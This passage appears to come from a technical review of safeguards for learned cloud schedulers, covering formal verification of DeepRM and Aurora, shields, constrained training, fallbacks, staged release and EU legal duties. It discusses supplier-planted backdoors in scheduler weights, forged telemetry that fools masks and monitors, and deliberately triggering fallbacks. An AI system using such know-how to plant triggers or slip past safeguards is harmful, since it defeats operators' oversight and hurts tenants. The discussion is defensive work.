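| 100% | Five small | Wait | Violated | Violated |
| 100% | Five large | Wait | Violated | Violated |

With either tool, each check took a few seconds, and a single decision was enough to produce a violation. Eliyahu and colleagues list DeepRM's network as having 20 neurons. Most of the 89,451 parameters in the published design are weights connecting its 4,460 inputs to those neurons. The solver mainly has to determine which neurons are active, and 20 neurons allow about a million combinations. Fixing the waiting jobs in advance rules out many of them.

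Readers can't tell which property whiRL proved, because the paper contradicts itself. It reports that property 1, the one about small jobs, held, but then describes the proved property as the one about a large job. The Verily result suggests that the description is right and the number is wrong. However, whiRL 2.0 found that when all the queued jobs are identical, DeepRM always ranks starting the second job above waiting. If that is also true of the network in the earlier whiRL tests, the small-job property must have held, because the policy would never wait with five identical jobs in the queue. The teams may have tested different networks, since Eliyahu and colleagues trained a new variant of DeepRM.

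The whiRL 2.0 finding would also explain why the network fails to wait when the cluster is full. These violations do little harm in DeepRM's own simulator, despite looking serious, because trying to start a job that doesn't fit moves time forward just as waiting does. In a production cluster, a filter like Borg's would rule out any machine without room for the job.

The violation that Verily found with small jobs matters more because all five jobs would fit at once, so waiting delays them for no benefit. Each job should take one time step, so a one-step wait doubles its slowdown from 1 to 2.

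An operator may not want the large-job property to hold. Once DeepRM starts a job that takes the whole cluster for 20 steps, every short job that arrives in that time has to wait. In the original experiments, DeepRM reduced average slowdown partly by holding back long jobs. A policy that held them back on an idle cluster could violate the property and still serve most tenants better.

Kazak and colleagues also found that DeepRM's network takes some inputs that seem to be used only to display the cluster on a screen. Certain values of these inputs trigger bad decisions even when all other inputs stay the same. An intruder who could write to them might change the schedule while every load figure remained correct. Random tests could easily miss this flaw, but the designers can fix it simply by removing those inputs and retraining the network.

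### Certified decisions and the Riverside thesis

Verification can also prove that, for one observation, no change up to a stated size leads to a different action. This proof is called a robustness certificate. The toy policy admits a job that requests four cores as long as the reading shows at least five free cores. If the reading is ten, the decision is certified against errors of up to five cores. If the reading is five, an error of one core can change the decision.

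The value of such certificates depends on how many real observations are far from a decision boundary. In stress tests by Khilji and colleagues, a gradient attack changed DeepRM's preferred action in 69.8% of the states examined, so at most 30.2% could have a certificate against changes of that size. That isn't necessarily alarming, because a certificate covers only the decision, not its effect on tenants, and the attack hardly raised the average slowdown.

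*Safety-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning in Job Scheduling* (Wang, 2023), a master's thesis from the University of California, Riverside, reports two bounded checks on a learned scheduler: that it never waits when the machines are empty and jobs are available, and that it always waits when the machines are full. The thesis describes the scheduler as one "with verified decision robustness", but it does not report certificates of the kind discussed above.

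Wang trained separate schedulers for three streams of jobs (periodic, sporadic and random) and checked each over one scheduling window, which is how far ahead the scheduler tracks the machines' use. The first property held for all three streams, but the second held only for periodic jobs. The results were the same with either of two learning algorithms. Neither check covers altered observations, so the results don't show how much a tenant could achieve with a false job description.

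The thesis defines a scheduler as unsafe if a job misses its deadline, yet neither verified property involves deadlines. The evidence on deadlines comes from simulation, where a run-time safeguard that separately checks each action reduced the number of missed deadlines. Wang acknowledges that the properties are loose and warns that verifying a stricter one could take an "astronomical" amount of time.

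### How far the method scales

Verification quickly becomes harder as the number of successive decisions, k, grows, because each extra decision adds another copy of the network. In the worst case, the work doubles with each added neuron, so a network with n neurons can take work proportional to 2ⁿ for one decision and 2ᵏⁿ for k decisions. For DeepRM's 20 neurons, that is about a million combinations for one decision and a trillion for two.

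Solvers usually avoid most of these combinations, but checking time can still grow sharply with the number of steps. One of whiRL's checks on Aurora, which has 48 neurons, took seconds for up to three steps, minutes for four to six, and hours for seven or eight. At nine steps, it was still unfinished after 24 hours. Eliyahu and colleagues used a single processor thread and note that running parts of the search in parallel would help. For an autoscaler that decides every 15 seconds, however, eight steps cover only two minutes. A starved job or a growing backlog may take an hour to appear, and checking an hour would require 240 steps.

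The number of neurons can also understate the size of the verification problem. Eliyahu and colleagues list Decima with only 48 neurons, but Decima applies the same small network to every stage of a job, so a query about a queue with 200 stages would need roughly 200 copies to cover one decision. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) cites a study of this problem, "Scalable verification of GNN-based job schedulers" (GNN stands for graph neural network).

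Verification tools can also check only certain kinds of policy. whiRL handles networks that have no memory and don't choose actions at random. DeepRM normally gives each action a probability, so Eliyahu and colleagues trained a version that always makes the same choice for the same input. Their proof doesn't apply to the original. If the original gives waiting a probability of 1%, it will wait about once in 100 such decisions, even if another action always ranks higher. whiRL also couldn't check the scheduler in the 2022 cloud backdoor experiment, because that scheduler has a memory.

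*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes a different approach that can handle randomness. It trains a second neural network on samples of the system's behaviour to serve as a certificate, and a solver then checks that the certificate is valid everywhere. For a simple liveness property without randomness, the certificate could be a number that is never negative and falls by at least one at each step until a job starts. If the number begins at 12, the job must start within 12 steps. The solver relies on a full model of the system, which an operator can write for a small simulator but not for a public cloud with thousands of tenants.

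*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still lists scale as a challenge in verifying neural networks, along with the limited range of properties that engineers can express for them. For reinforcement learning, it adds the problem of producing correct and useful abstractions of the environment, which better solvers wouldn't remove. For example, if an abstraction of a cloud left out retries, it could yield a valid proof that a queue always clears, even though the real queue might not.

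### Choosing what to prove

A proof about every input covers the inputs that an attacker chooses. If a supplier plants a backdoor in the toy policy's weights and the solver still proves that the policy never admits a job larger than f, no trigger can make the policy admit one. The proof has an advantage over acceptance tests because the operator doesn't need to find the trigger or know how the supplier trained the policy.

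Verification can prove only the properties that the operator thinks to state. The 2022 cloud backdoor sent jobs to machines with long queues, which wouldn't violate any of the four DeepRM properties. A property that rules this out might forbid choosing a machine whose queue is more than one second longer than the shortest. The operator would have to choose the limit, and a low one would also forbid some sensible decisions, such as sending a computing job to a suitable machine with a slightly longer queue.

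None of the published DeepRM properties covers a tenant who manipulates the scheduler. To test for this, an engineer could give two copies of the network queues that differ only in one job's description, then search for a case where the altered description gets the job started earlier. Any scheduler that favours short jobs would violate a property that forbids all such gains, so a more useful property might limit how many places a job can gain from a given change.

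A proof about the scheduler alone can also miss failures caused by interactions between programs. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a self-driving vehicle with a path planner, a limit on steering at low speed and a safety system that brakes near obstacles. Each was sensible by itself, but on a sharp turn the steering limit took the vehicle off its path. The safety system then slowed the vehicle, which tightened the steering limit further and could leave it stuck at the corner. An autoscaler and a health checker can similarly make each other's mistakes worse. The AWS outage of October 2025 showed this problem in other automated systems.

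### Proofs after retraining

A proof applies only to the set of weights that was verified. Suppose retraining changes the toy policy slightly, so that it admits a job if 2 · ReLU(f − 0.9d) − 1 is above 0. If cores are counted in whole numbers, the new policy still never admits a job that is too large when 14 or fewer cores are free, but with 15 free it admits a job that requests 16. Tests on machines with 14 or fewer cores would miss this violation, but a solver would find it immediately.

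Performance scores don't reliably reveal such changes either. whiRL 2.0's developers found that retrained agents with equal reward can behave differently in unfamiliar conditions. The results on Aurora may be an example. Using whiRL, Eliyahu and colleagues found a case in which Aurora kept reducing its sending rate although network conditions were excellent. The later whiRL 2.0 paper reports a proof that Aurora eventually increases its rate in such conditions, but doesn't explain why the results differ. Different weights or a different description of the network conditions could account for it.

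Eliyahu and colleagues propose running the checks during training as an acceptance test. When they tried this on Aurora, the network satisfied two of four properties after the first training episode, but six more episodes didn't make it satisfy the other two. They suggest that the reward heavily penalised some failures but not others. If so, the designer would have to change the reward or override the policy in the situations where the checks found counterexamples. The designer can also use the counterexamples for adversarial training, but the operator then has to verify the new weights.

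Checks that take seconds, like those on DeepRM, are fast enough to repeat before every release. A proof that takes four and a half hours could still fit a weekly release, but it is too slow for a controller that changes while running. The Rossi autoscaler is such a controller, but its table may be small enough to check without a solver. After each update, a short program could look up the preferred action in each changed row and confirm, for example, that removing a container is never the preferred action when processor use is above 90%.

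## Run-time safeguards, staged release and legal duties

Proofs can't rule out every failure, so operators also need run-time safeguards and a staged release that limits the damage if those safeguards fail.

### Blocking actions that break hard limits

An action mask removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses. *Agentic-Kube* (2026), a learned scheduler for Kubernetes, masks every machine without enough free processor capacity or memory for the waiting container. It adds a large negative number to the machine's score, so the policy has almost no chance of choosing it. If three machines score 5, 3 and 2 and the first has no room, the policy chooses between the other two.

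Some actions are possible now but cause trouble later, such as giving away the last spare machine shortly before another one fails. A shield accounts for these later effects. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how to build one. Engineers supply a model of the environment and a safety property, and software calculates the risk of violating that property for every state and action. The shield then masks any action whose risk exceeds a threshold, such as 1% or 0.1%. The demonstrations use small grid worlds, and a shield for a public cloud would need a far larger model. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that shields often depend on a model, a predefined safe set or an outside supervisor.

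A shield can also correct an action instead of forbidding it. *A Stackelberg Game Framework with Drainability Guardrails for Pricing and Scaling* (2026) applies this to a platform that rents graphics processors to several tenants. The controller proposes a price and a number of servers, and the shield raises the price just enough that

demand ≤ (1 − ζ) × servers × jobs each server can process per second

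With ten servers that each process ten jobs a second and a safety margin ζ of 0.1, the price rises until demand is at most 90 jobs a second, so any backlog shrinks. If the shield can't certify the proposal at any price, it takes an emergency action without a guarantee. Similarly, the guarantee in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) holds only if the system starts in a state that the safety controller can handle, which may not be the case for a cloud that has just lost a data centre.

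Blocking unsafe actions during training can teach the policy that they are safe. Suppose the policy proposes removing a container, the shield blocks the removal, and response times stay good. If the training software credits that result to the proposed removal, the policy learns that removing containers is harmless. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends learning from the action the system actually carried out.

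Ding and Wang (2026), in *HELIOS*, tested action limits on cloud placement in a simulator. A language model wrote short placement programs in advance, and the best one then managed 200 services across AWS, Azure and Google Cloud. It was not trained by reinforcement learning, but the same limits could surround a learned policy:

- A machine must have room for a service's reserved capacity.
- Premium services, 30% of the total, never run on cheap, interruptible spot machines.
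- At most 5% of services move in one five-minute step.
- A service stays put for at least 30 minutes before a move and 30 minutes after it.
- The software drops or corrects any proposal that breaks these limits.

The table shows the effect of removing all the limits at once. A violation is a step in which a service is down or its machine is overloaded.

| Rate of spot interruptions | Cost with limits | Premium violations with limits | Cost without limits | Premium violations without limits |
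|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | $731 | 0.17% | $219 | 0.18% |
| Four times normal | $691 | 0.17% | $146 | 0.16% |
| Ten times normal | $1,412 | 0.17% | $825 | 97.68% |

At normal and fourfold interruption rates, the limits more than tripled the bill and made almost no difference to premium services. An operator who judged the limits by an ordinary month would probably remove them. But at ten times the normal rate, premium services without the limits were in violation nearly all the time. The test doesn't show which limit mattered most.

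Ding and Wang argue that their limits hold for any program, even a hostile one, and that the control loop always completes its step. Their proof that the step completes covers a program that crashes with an error but not one that runs forever, which produces no error, so the operator would have to add a time limit.

The limits didn't prevent bad decisions that stayed within them. One candidate program kept moving services off lightly used machines, which left services in violation 61% of the time. It made 2,052 moves in a two-day test, well below the 5,760 that the limits allowed. A reinforcement-learning controller under the same limits stopped using spot machines altogether, and its bill in a three-day test was $1,575, compared with $723 for the best program.

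A permitted action can also be unfair to one tenant. Suppose two tenants request 8 and 4 cores when only 10 are available, and a safeguard scales the requests down in proportion, to about 6.7 and 3.3 cores. If the first tenant exaggerates its needs and requests 16 instead, the split becomes 8 and 2. The total is within the limit both times, but the exaggeration takes about 1.3 cores from the second tenant. A separate limit on how much service each tenant can lose would address this more directly than a limit on the total.

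Limits can also conflict. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues give an example from Singapore, where a self-driving car may be unable to keep a metre away from a badly parked vehicle without crossing a double white line. Similarly, after a power failure, a scheduler may be unable to keep three copies of a database in three separate zones without overloading a machine. The operator has to decide beforehand which limit takes priority.

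Masks and shields often rely on the same telemetry as the policy. An intruder who reports free capacity that doesn't exist misleads the safeguards as well as the policy, so the mask allows a job that won't fit. In Kubernetes, the machine may still reject the container after a second check based on local information. The rejection prevents an overload, but the container may restart repeatedly without ever running properly.

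### Training with a cost limit

Constrained training teaches the policy to maximise a reward while keeping a second quantity below a limit. The designer chooses the limit, and the training software adjusts the weight of the penalty for exceeding it. Venkataswamy (2022) used this method in *Job Scheduling in Datacenters using Constraint Controlled RL* for data centres that run partly on wind and solar power, where the number of available machines changes with the weather. The reward was the value of the jobs, and the limited quantity was the number of delayed jobs at each time step.

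Training follows the gradient of

reward − λ × cost

The multiplier λ sets the current price of a delay. A controller of the kind used in thermostats updates it in each round:

λ = Kₚ × excess + Kᵢ × accumulated excess + K_d × latest rise in cost

The excess is the cost minus the limit. Each of the three constants sets the strength of one term, and λ never falls below zero. One of Venkataswamy's settings was Kₚ = 2, Kᵢ = 1 and K_d = 1. Suppose the limit is 20, the cost has just risen from 22 to 23, and the accumulated excess is now 7. Then λ = 2 × 3 + 7 + 1 = 14. If the cost falls to 20 in the next round, λ drops to 7, because the accumulated excess is still 7. If the cost falls to 18 instead, λ drops to 1.

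In a simulator with ten machines or other resources, the scheduler earned 12–14% more job value than the hand-written rules when the job arrival rate was 60–80%, and 1–6% more at 100–120%. With job logs from a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory, it earned 6–12% more at 80% and 5–10% more at higher rates. It completed about as many synthetic jobs as a rule that favours early deadlines.

The paper claims an improvement over schedulers without this kind of constraint, but its published comparisons are with hand-written rules and other settings of the same method, so they don't separate the benefit of the constraint from the benefit of learning. The natural comparison would have been an ordinary learned scheduler with the same reward.

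Constrained training also doesn't block any actions. The multiplier λ rises after the cost has exceeded the limit, so violations occur during training. If the operator then freezes the policy, λ stops changing, and nothing enforces the limit when the workload shifts. An action mask still works then, so constrained training is better used with a mask than in place of one.

The limit applies to the total cost, so all the delayed jobs could belong to one tenant. Venkataswamy compared limits of 2,000 and 7,000 and warned that a lenient limit might let the scheduler favour high-value jobs over low-value ones. A separate limit for each tenant would keep the delays from all falling on one tenant, but a large cloud would need thousands of multipliers. If an intruder can hide delays from the training software, λ will also be too low.

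### Safeguards around a learning controller

Every server in a cloud also runs small control programs that manage things like memory and processor speed. Wang, Berger and colleagues (2022) counted 77 such programs on Microsoft's Azure servers and estimated that 35% could benefit from learning on the server itself, though none used it at the time. Their framework for building programs that do, *SOL*, requires developers to write safeguards along with the learning code.

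SOL runs two separate loops. One collects data, updates the model and makes predictions, while the other acts at regular intervals even if no prediction has arrived. The safeguards work in this order:

1. A data check discards readings outside the possible range.
2. An accuracy check tests the model regularly. If the model fails, SOL substitutes a cautious default prediction while the model keeps learning.
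3. Every prediction has an expiry time. If there is no fresh one, the program takes a conservative action.
4. A separate check measures the effect on customers or the server and stops the program's actions if they do harm.
5. A clean-up function lets an engineer shut the program down and restore the server without knowing how the program works.

Wang and colleagues tested these safeguards on a reinforcement-learning program that chooses a processor speed every second. Higher speeds help some workloads but use more power. The researchers introduced one fault at a time:

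| Fault | Effect without the safeguard | Effect with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of readings impossible | 17% lower performance | No loss |
| Model always picks the highest speed | 268% more power | 18% more power |
| Predictions stop for 30 seconds | 36% more power | 3% more power |

The figures for the broken model come from a workload that mostly waits for a disk and gains nothing from a faster processor. The same model still gave good results on a workload that does benefit from a faster processor, so an operator watching only that workload would have missed the fault.

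In another test, a program decided which data to keep in fast memory while the workload alternated between activity and sleep. It met its target 66% of the time without safeguards and 90% with all of them. The accuracy check and the final check worked best together, because the first kept bad predictions from causing new violations and the second ended violations already under way.

These results come from real hardware, but the tests used a single server and included no attacker. The data check catches only impossible values, and an intruder would presumably send plausible ones. The accuracy check for processor speed uses the same instruction count as the model, so one false count could mislead both. The final check uses other processor counters, which gives some protection if the intruder can't change those as well.

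A tenant could also exploit the program even when its readings are accurate. The program treats a workload as benefiting from a faster processor if it executes more instructions per second. A tenant could therefore get a higher speed, and waste the operator's power, by running a pointless calculation.

### Switching to a fallback

A fallback is a simpler controller that takes over when the learned one seems unreliable. The operator needs a signal for when to switch. *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) compares three signals using the video-streaming controller Pensieve. The fallback was a hand-written rule based on how much video the player had stored.

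Novelty detection learns the range of normal network conditions and raises an alarm when recent conditions fall outside it. In the experiment, three alarms in a row caused a switch. The other two signals measure disagreement among five neural networks trained from different random starting values. One compares the actions that five policies recommend, and the other compares five estimates of future reward for the same policy. If this disagreement fluctuates over several steps, the system switches.

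The tests used six sets of network conditions. When Pensieve trained and ran on the same set, it beat the fallback every time. In the 30 combinations where the sets differed, it usually did worse than the fallback and sometimes worse than choosing resolutions at random. All three signals improved its average, median and worst results under unfamiliar conditions.

Novelty detection had the best average and worst-case results. Disagreement about future reward had the best single result, because it let Pensieve continue in some unfamiliar conditions that it could handle. Disagreement about actions did worse than random choice on average. Rotman and colleagues suggest that good policies can choose different actions even in familiar conditions, so the threshold for disagreement had to be too tolerant. The same problem could arise in scheduling, where two machines are often equally good choices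 for a job.

Novelty detection also needed the least computation, taking less than eight seconds to train and about half a millisecond per decision. Each extra policy took about eight hours to train. In familiar conditions, however, all three protected versions scored below unprotected Pensieve because they sometimes switched unnecessarily. A more sensitive threshold gives better protection but loses more of the benefit of learning.

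An attacker who knows that unusual traffic triggers the switch to the fallback can send such traffic to disable the learned policy, then attack the fallback's known weaknesses. Another of the SOL programs lends a customer's idle processor cores to a different VM, and stops lending when the customer's work waits too long for a core. A tenant who alternates between idleness and sudden demand might be able to trigger that safeguard repeatedly and deprive the other VM of borrowed capacity. Neither paper includes tests of deliberate triggering.

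The fallback may also perform worse than the learned policy in the conditions that cause the switch. In the ten-second delay test by Khilji and colleagues, switching from the Rossi autoscaler to the bundled threshold rule would have made the service worse. Operators should therefore test the fallback under delayed and falsified telemetry too. A fallback that holds capacity steady for a few minutes might be safer than one that reacts to bad readings.

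*Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) recommends testing fallbacks in drills before deployment. For electricity shortages, it proposes rotating power cuts with a cap on how unequally they affect different groups. A cloud provider could set a similar cap on the capacity each tenant loses. The cap would apply only while the fallback is in control, so it wouldn't protect a tenant whom the learned policy treats unfairly without triggering an alarm.

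### Explaining decisions to operators

Engineers can sometimes describe a learned scheduler's behaviour with simpler rules. To show that tenants could gain by splitting stages of their jobs, Zhang and colleagues first had to work out which jobs Decima favoured. They recorded five sets of its decisions and described each job by seven features that an operator would understand, such as its remaining run time and whether the free executor had already worked on it.

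They explained each decision in two steps. First, they used a small decision tree to explain the choice of job. If no waiting job was local to the executor, they added a group of 15 trees that compared jobs in pairs and picked the right job in 88% of test pairs. Then they explained the choice of stage within a job by finding the ordinary scheduling rule that matched Decima most often. First come, first served matched 71% of choices for local jobs, and running the smallest stage first matched 83% for other jobs.

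In the test recording, 347 of 395 decisions went to local jobs. If the match rates hold there, the two rules would reproduce Decima's exact choice of stage at most about 72% of the time. An operator could learn Decima's general behavior from the rules, but more than a quarter of its decisions would remain unexplained.

The explanations also come from ordinary workloads, so, like acceptance tests, they would miss a backdoor that none of the recorded jobs triggered. The method is better suited to finding weaknesses in normal behaviour, such as the preference for small stages. An operator who knows about a weakness can write a limit or retrain the policy, but a tenant who learns of it can exploit it before the operator does either.

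*Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an interpretable copy of the policy to control a mobile network. The copy sometimes proposes actions that break limits, so fixed rules first correct those actions. A small neural network then estimates the remaining risk. If the risk is too high, the system reuses an earlier decision that worked under similar conditions. Engineers can read the copy and the rules, but the risk estimate still comes from a neural network, which an attacker might be able to fool.

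### Release in stages

Operators can first test a new scheduler on recorded workloads, where its mistakes harm nobody. Replay takes few resources and can include past outages, delayed telemetry and deliberately altered job descriptions. But the recorded requests don't change when the scheduler causes new delays, so replay can't reproduce a retry storm.

In the next stage, shadow running, the new scheduler receives live telemetry and the software records its decisions without carrying them out. The operator can check how quickly it decides, how often it proposes something forbidden and how often it disagrees with the current scheduler. Shadow running can hide errors that build up. Suppose a service has ten containers and a shadow autoscaler wrongly proposes removing one at every step. The real service stays at ten, so the log shows a series of small, separate mistakes. If the autoscaler were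 in control, the service would be down to one container after nine steps.

After that, the scheduler can control a small share of the machines, preferably one whole small cluster so that queues and retries behave normally. The operator should compare it with a similar cluster running the old scheduler during the same hours, since traffic may change from week to week. The operator also needs results for each tenant as well as averages. If the cluster holds 1% of the provider's machines, a disastrous policy can do only limited damage, unless the cluster shares a database or network service with the rest of the cloud.

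The waiting time before each expansion should depend on the task. Khilji and colleagues classify request routing as highly reversible, with feedback within seconds. The effects of placement and migration can take minutes or hours to appear and are hard to reverse. A few hours of supervision may therefore reveal more about a scheduler's routing than about its placement.

Before using the new scheduler more widely, the operator needs a tested way to return to the old one. Restoring the old weights is quick, but queues and retries can continue after the original mistake is corrected, as they did in several of the cloud outages. The rollback plan should therefore include spare capacity and a way to reject requests. If the controller keeps learning, the operator also has to restore a table or network saved before the problem began.

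*Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026) recommends reporting how often safeguards intervene alongside performance, violations, monitoring overhead and how often the fallback takes over. The intervention rate is hard to interpret alone because a rate of zero could mean that the policy behaves well or that the safeguard is reading false telemetry. The paper also warns against assuming that a circuit breaker or fallback provides a mathematical guarantee.

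### The rule of three

A release without failures limits how high the true failure rate is likely to be. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, an operator who sees no failures in n trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the operator would need about 4.7 million trials in total to support the one-in-a-million bound.

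An autoscaler that decides every 15 seconds makes 5,760 decisions a day and would take about 17 months to reach 3 million. A thousand autoscalers would reach that total together in about half a day, but their decisions wouldn't be independent, because the same traffic surge or network fault would affect all of them. Half a day is also too short to cover weekends and holiday sales. Successive decisions by one autoscaler depend on each other too, so a month of operation may contain far fewer independent trials than decisions.

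The rule of three assumes that inputs are drawn at random, so it gives no bound for attacks, in which the attacker chooses the inputs. If one in ten million ordinary inputs makes the scheduler fail, a test with 3 million random inputs has about a 74% chance of missing all such inputs. Evidence about attacks has to come from people who search for failures, or from a proof that covers every allowed input.

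### Whether a scheduler is high-risk under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places most of its technical duties on high-risk systems. Annex III lists these, including AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. That infrastructure includes cloud computing, so a cloud scheduler is high-risk under this entry only if it is intended as a safety component.

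The Act's 2024 text defines a safety component in Article 3 as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. Recital 55 describes safety components of critical infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people and property, but that the infrastructure doesn't need to function. One of its examples is a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre.

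Most learned schedulers and autoscalers probably fall outside this high-risk category. A cloud can't function without a scheduler, and the scheduler's purpose is to allocate capacity, not to protect a building or a person.

The answer is uncertain because a recital helps interpret a law's articles but doesn't override them. If a scheduler runs the software of an emergency call centre, its failure could endanger people, which might satisfy the second part of the Article 3 definition. The provider could argue that Annex III refers to the intended use, and that a general-purpose scheduler isn't intended as a safety component. This argument would be weaker if the provider marketed the scheduler for emergency services.

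Some related systems come closer to being safety components. A learned policy that shuts down machines when the cooling fails protects equipment directly. A learned safeguard that detects overheating might fit recital 55 better than the scheduler it supervises, since the cloud can run without the safeguard. Recital 55 excludes components used solely for cybersecurity, so a detector of forged telemetry probably wouldn't qualify. A fixed mask that only applies rules written by engineers probably isn't an AI system under the Act.

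The high-risk duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). If a scheduler counts as high-risk, its provider will have to manage risks, keep logs and allow human oversight. Article 15 also requires suitable measures against poisoned training data, poisoned models and inputs designed to cause mistakes. For systems that keep learning in use, it requires measures against feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later training.

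### Security and incident duties under NIS2 and DORA

Cloud providers have security duties whether or not their scheduler uses AI. The EU's NIS2 directive, which member states apply through national law, requires providers to manage risks to their systems, including risks from suppliers and software development, and to plan for handling incidents and keeping services running. The directive doesn't mention learned schedulers, but a provider that buys a trained policy would still have to consider the supplier's security.

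The provider must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and normally a final report within a month of that notification. Under Implementing Regulation 2024/2690, an incident is significant if a cloud service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. It is also significant if availability is limited for more than an hour for over 5% of the service's users in the EU, or over one million of them, whichever is smaller. A service that is considerably slower than usual can count as having limited availability.

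A scheduler that starved 1% of a small provider's customers of resources for a week would not reach the 5% threshold. The provider might still have to report the incident for another reason, such as a large financial loss. A suspected malicious act that compromises the integrity of data related to the service also counts as significant, however few users it affects. Forged scheduler telemetry could plausibly qualify, but the regulation doesn't mention telemetry.

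The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers banks, insurers and other financial firms. A bank remains responsible for its compliance when it uses a cloud provider. Its contract with the provider must cover matters such as service levels, help during incidents and, for important functions, rights to inspect the provider. European financial supervisors can also oversee technology providers that they designate as critical. Their first list, published in November 2025, included AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

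DORA doesn't classify schedulers either, but its deadlines affect what an operator should record. A bank must send its first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it, so it may need the cloud provider to explain quickly why a service lost capacity. To explain a learned scheduler's decision, the provider should store the observation, the version of the weights, the proposed action and any change made by a safeguard. Without the observation, engineers couldn't tell whether the policy made a bad decision on accurate data or a reasonable one on forged data.
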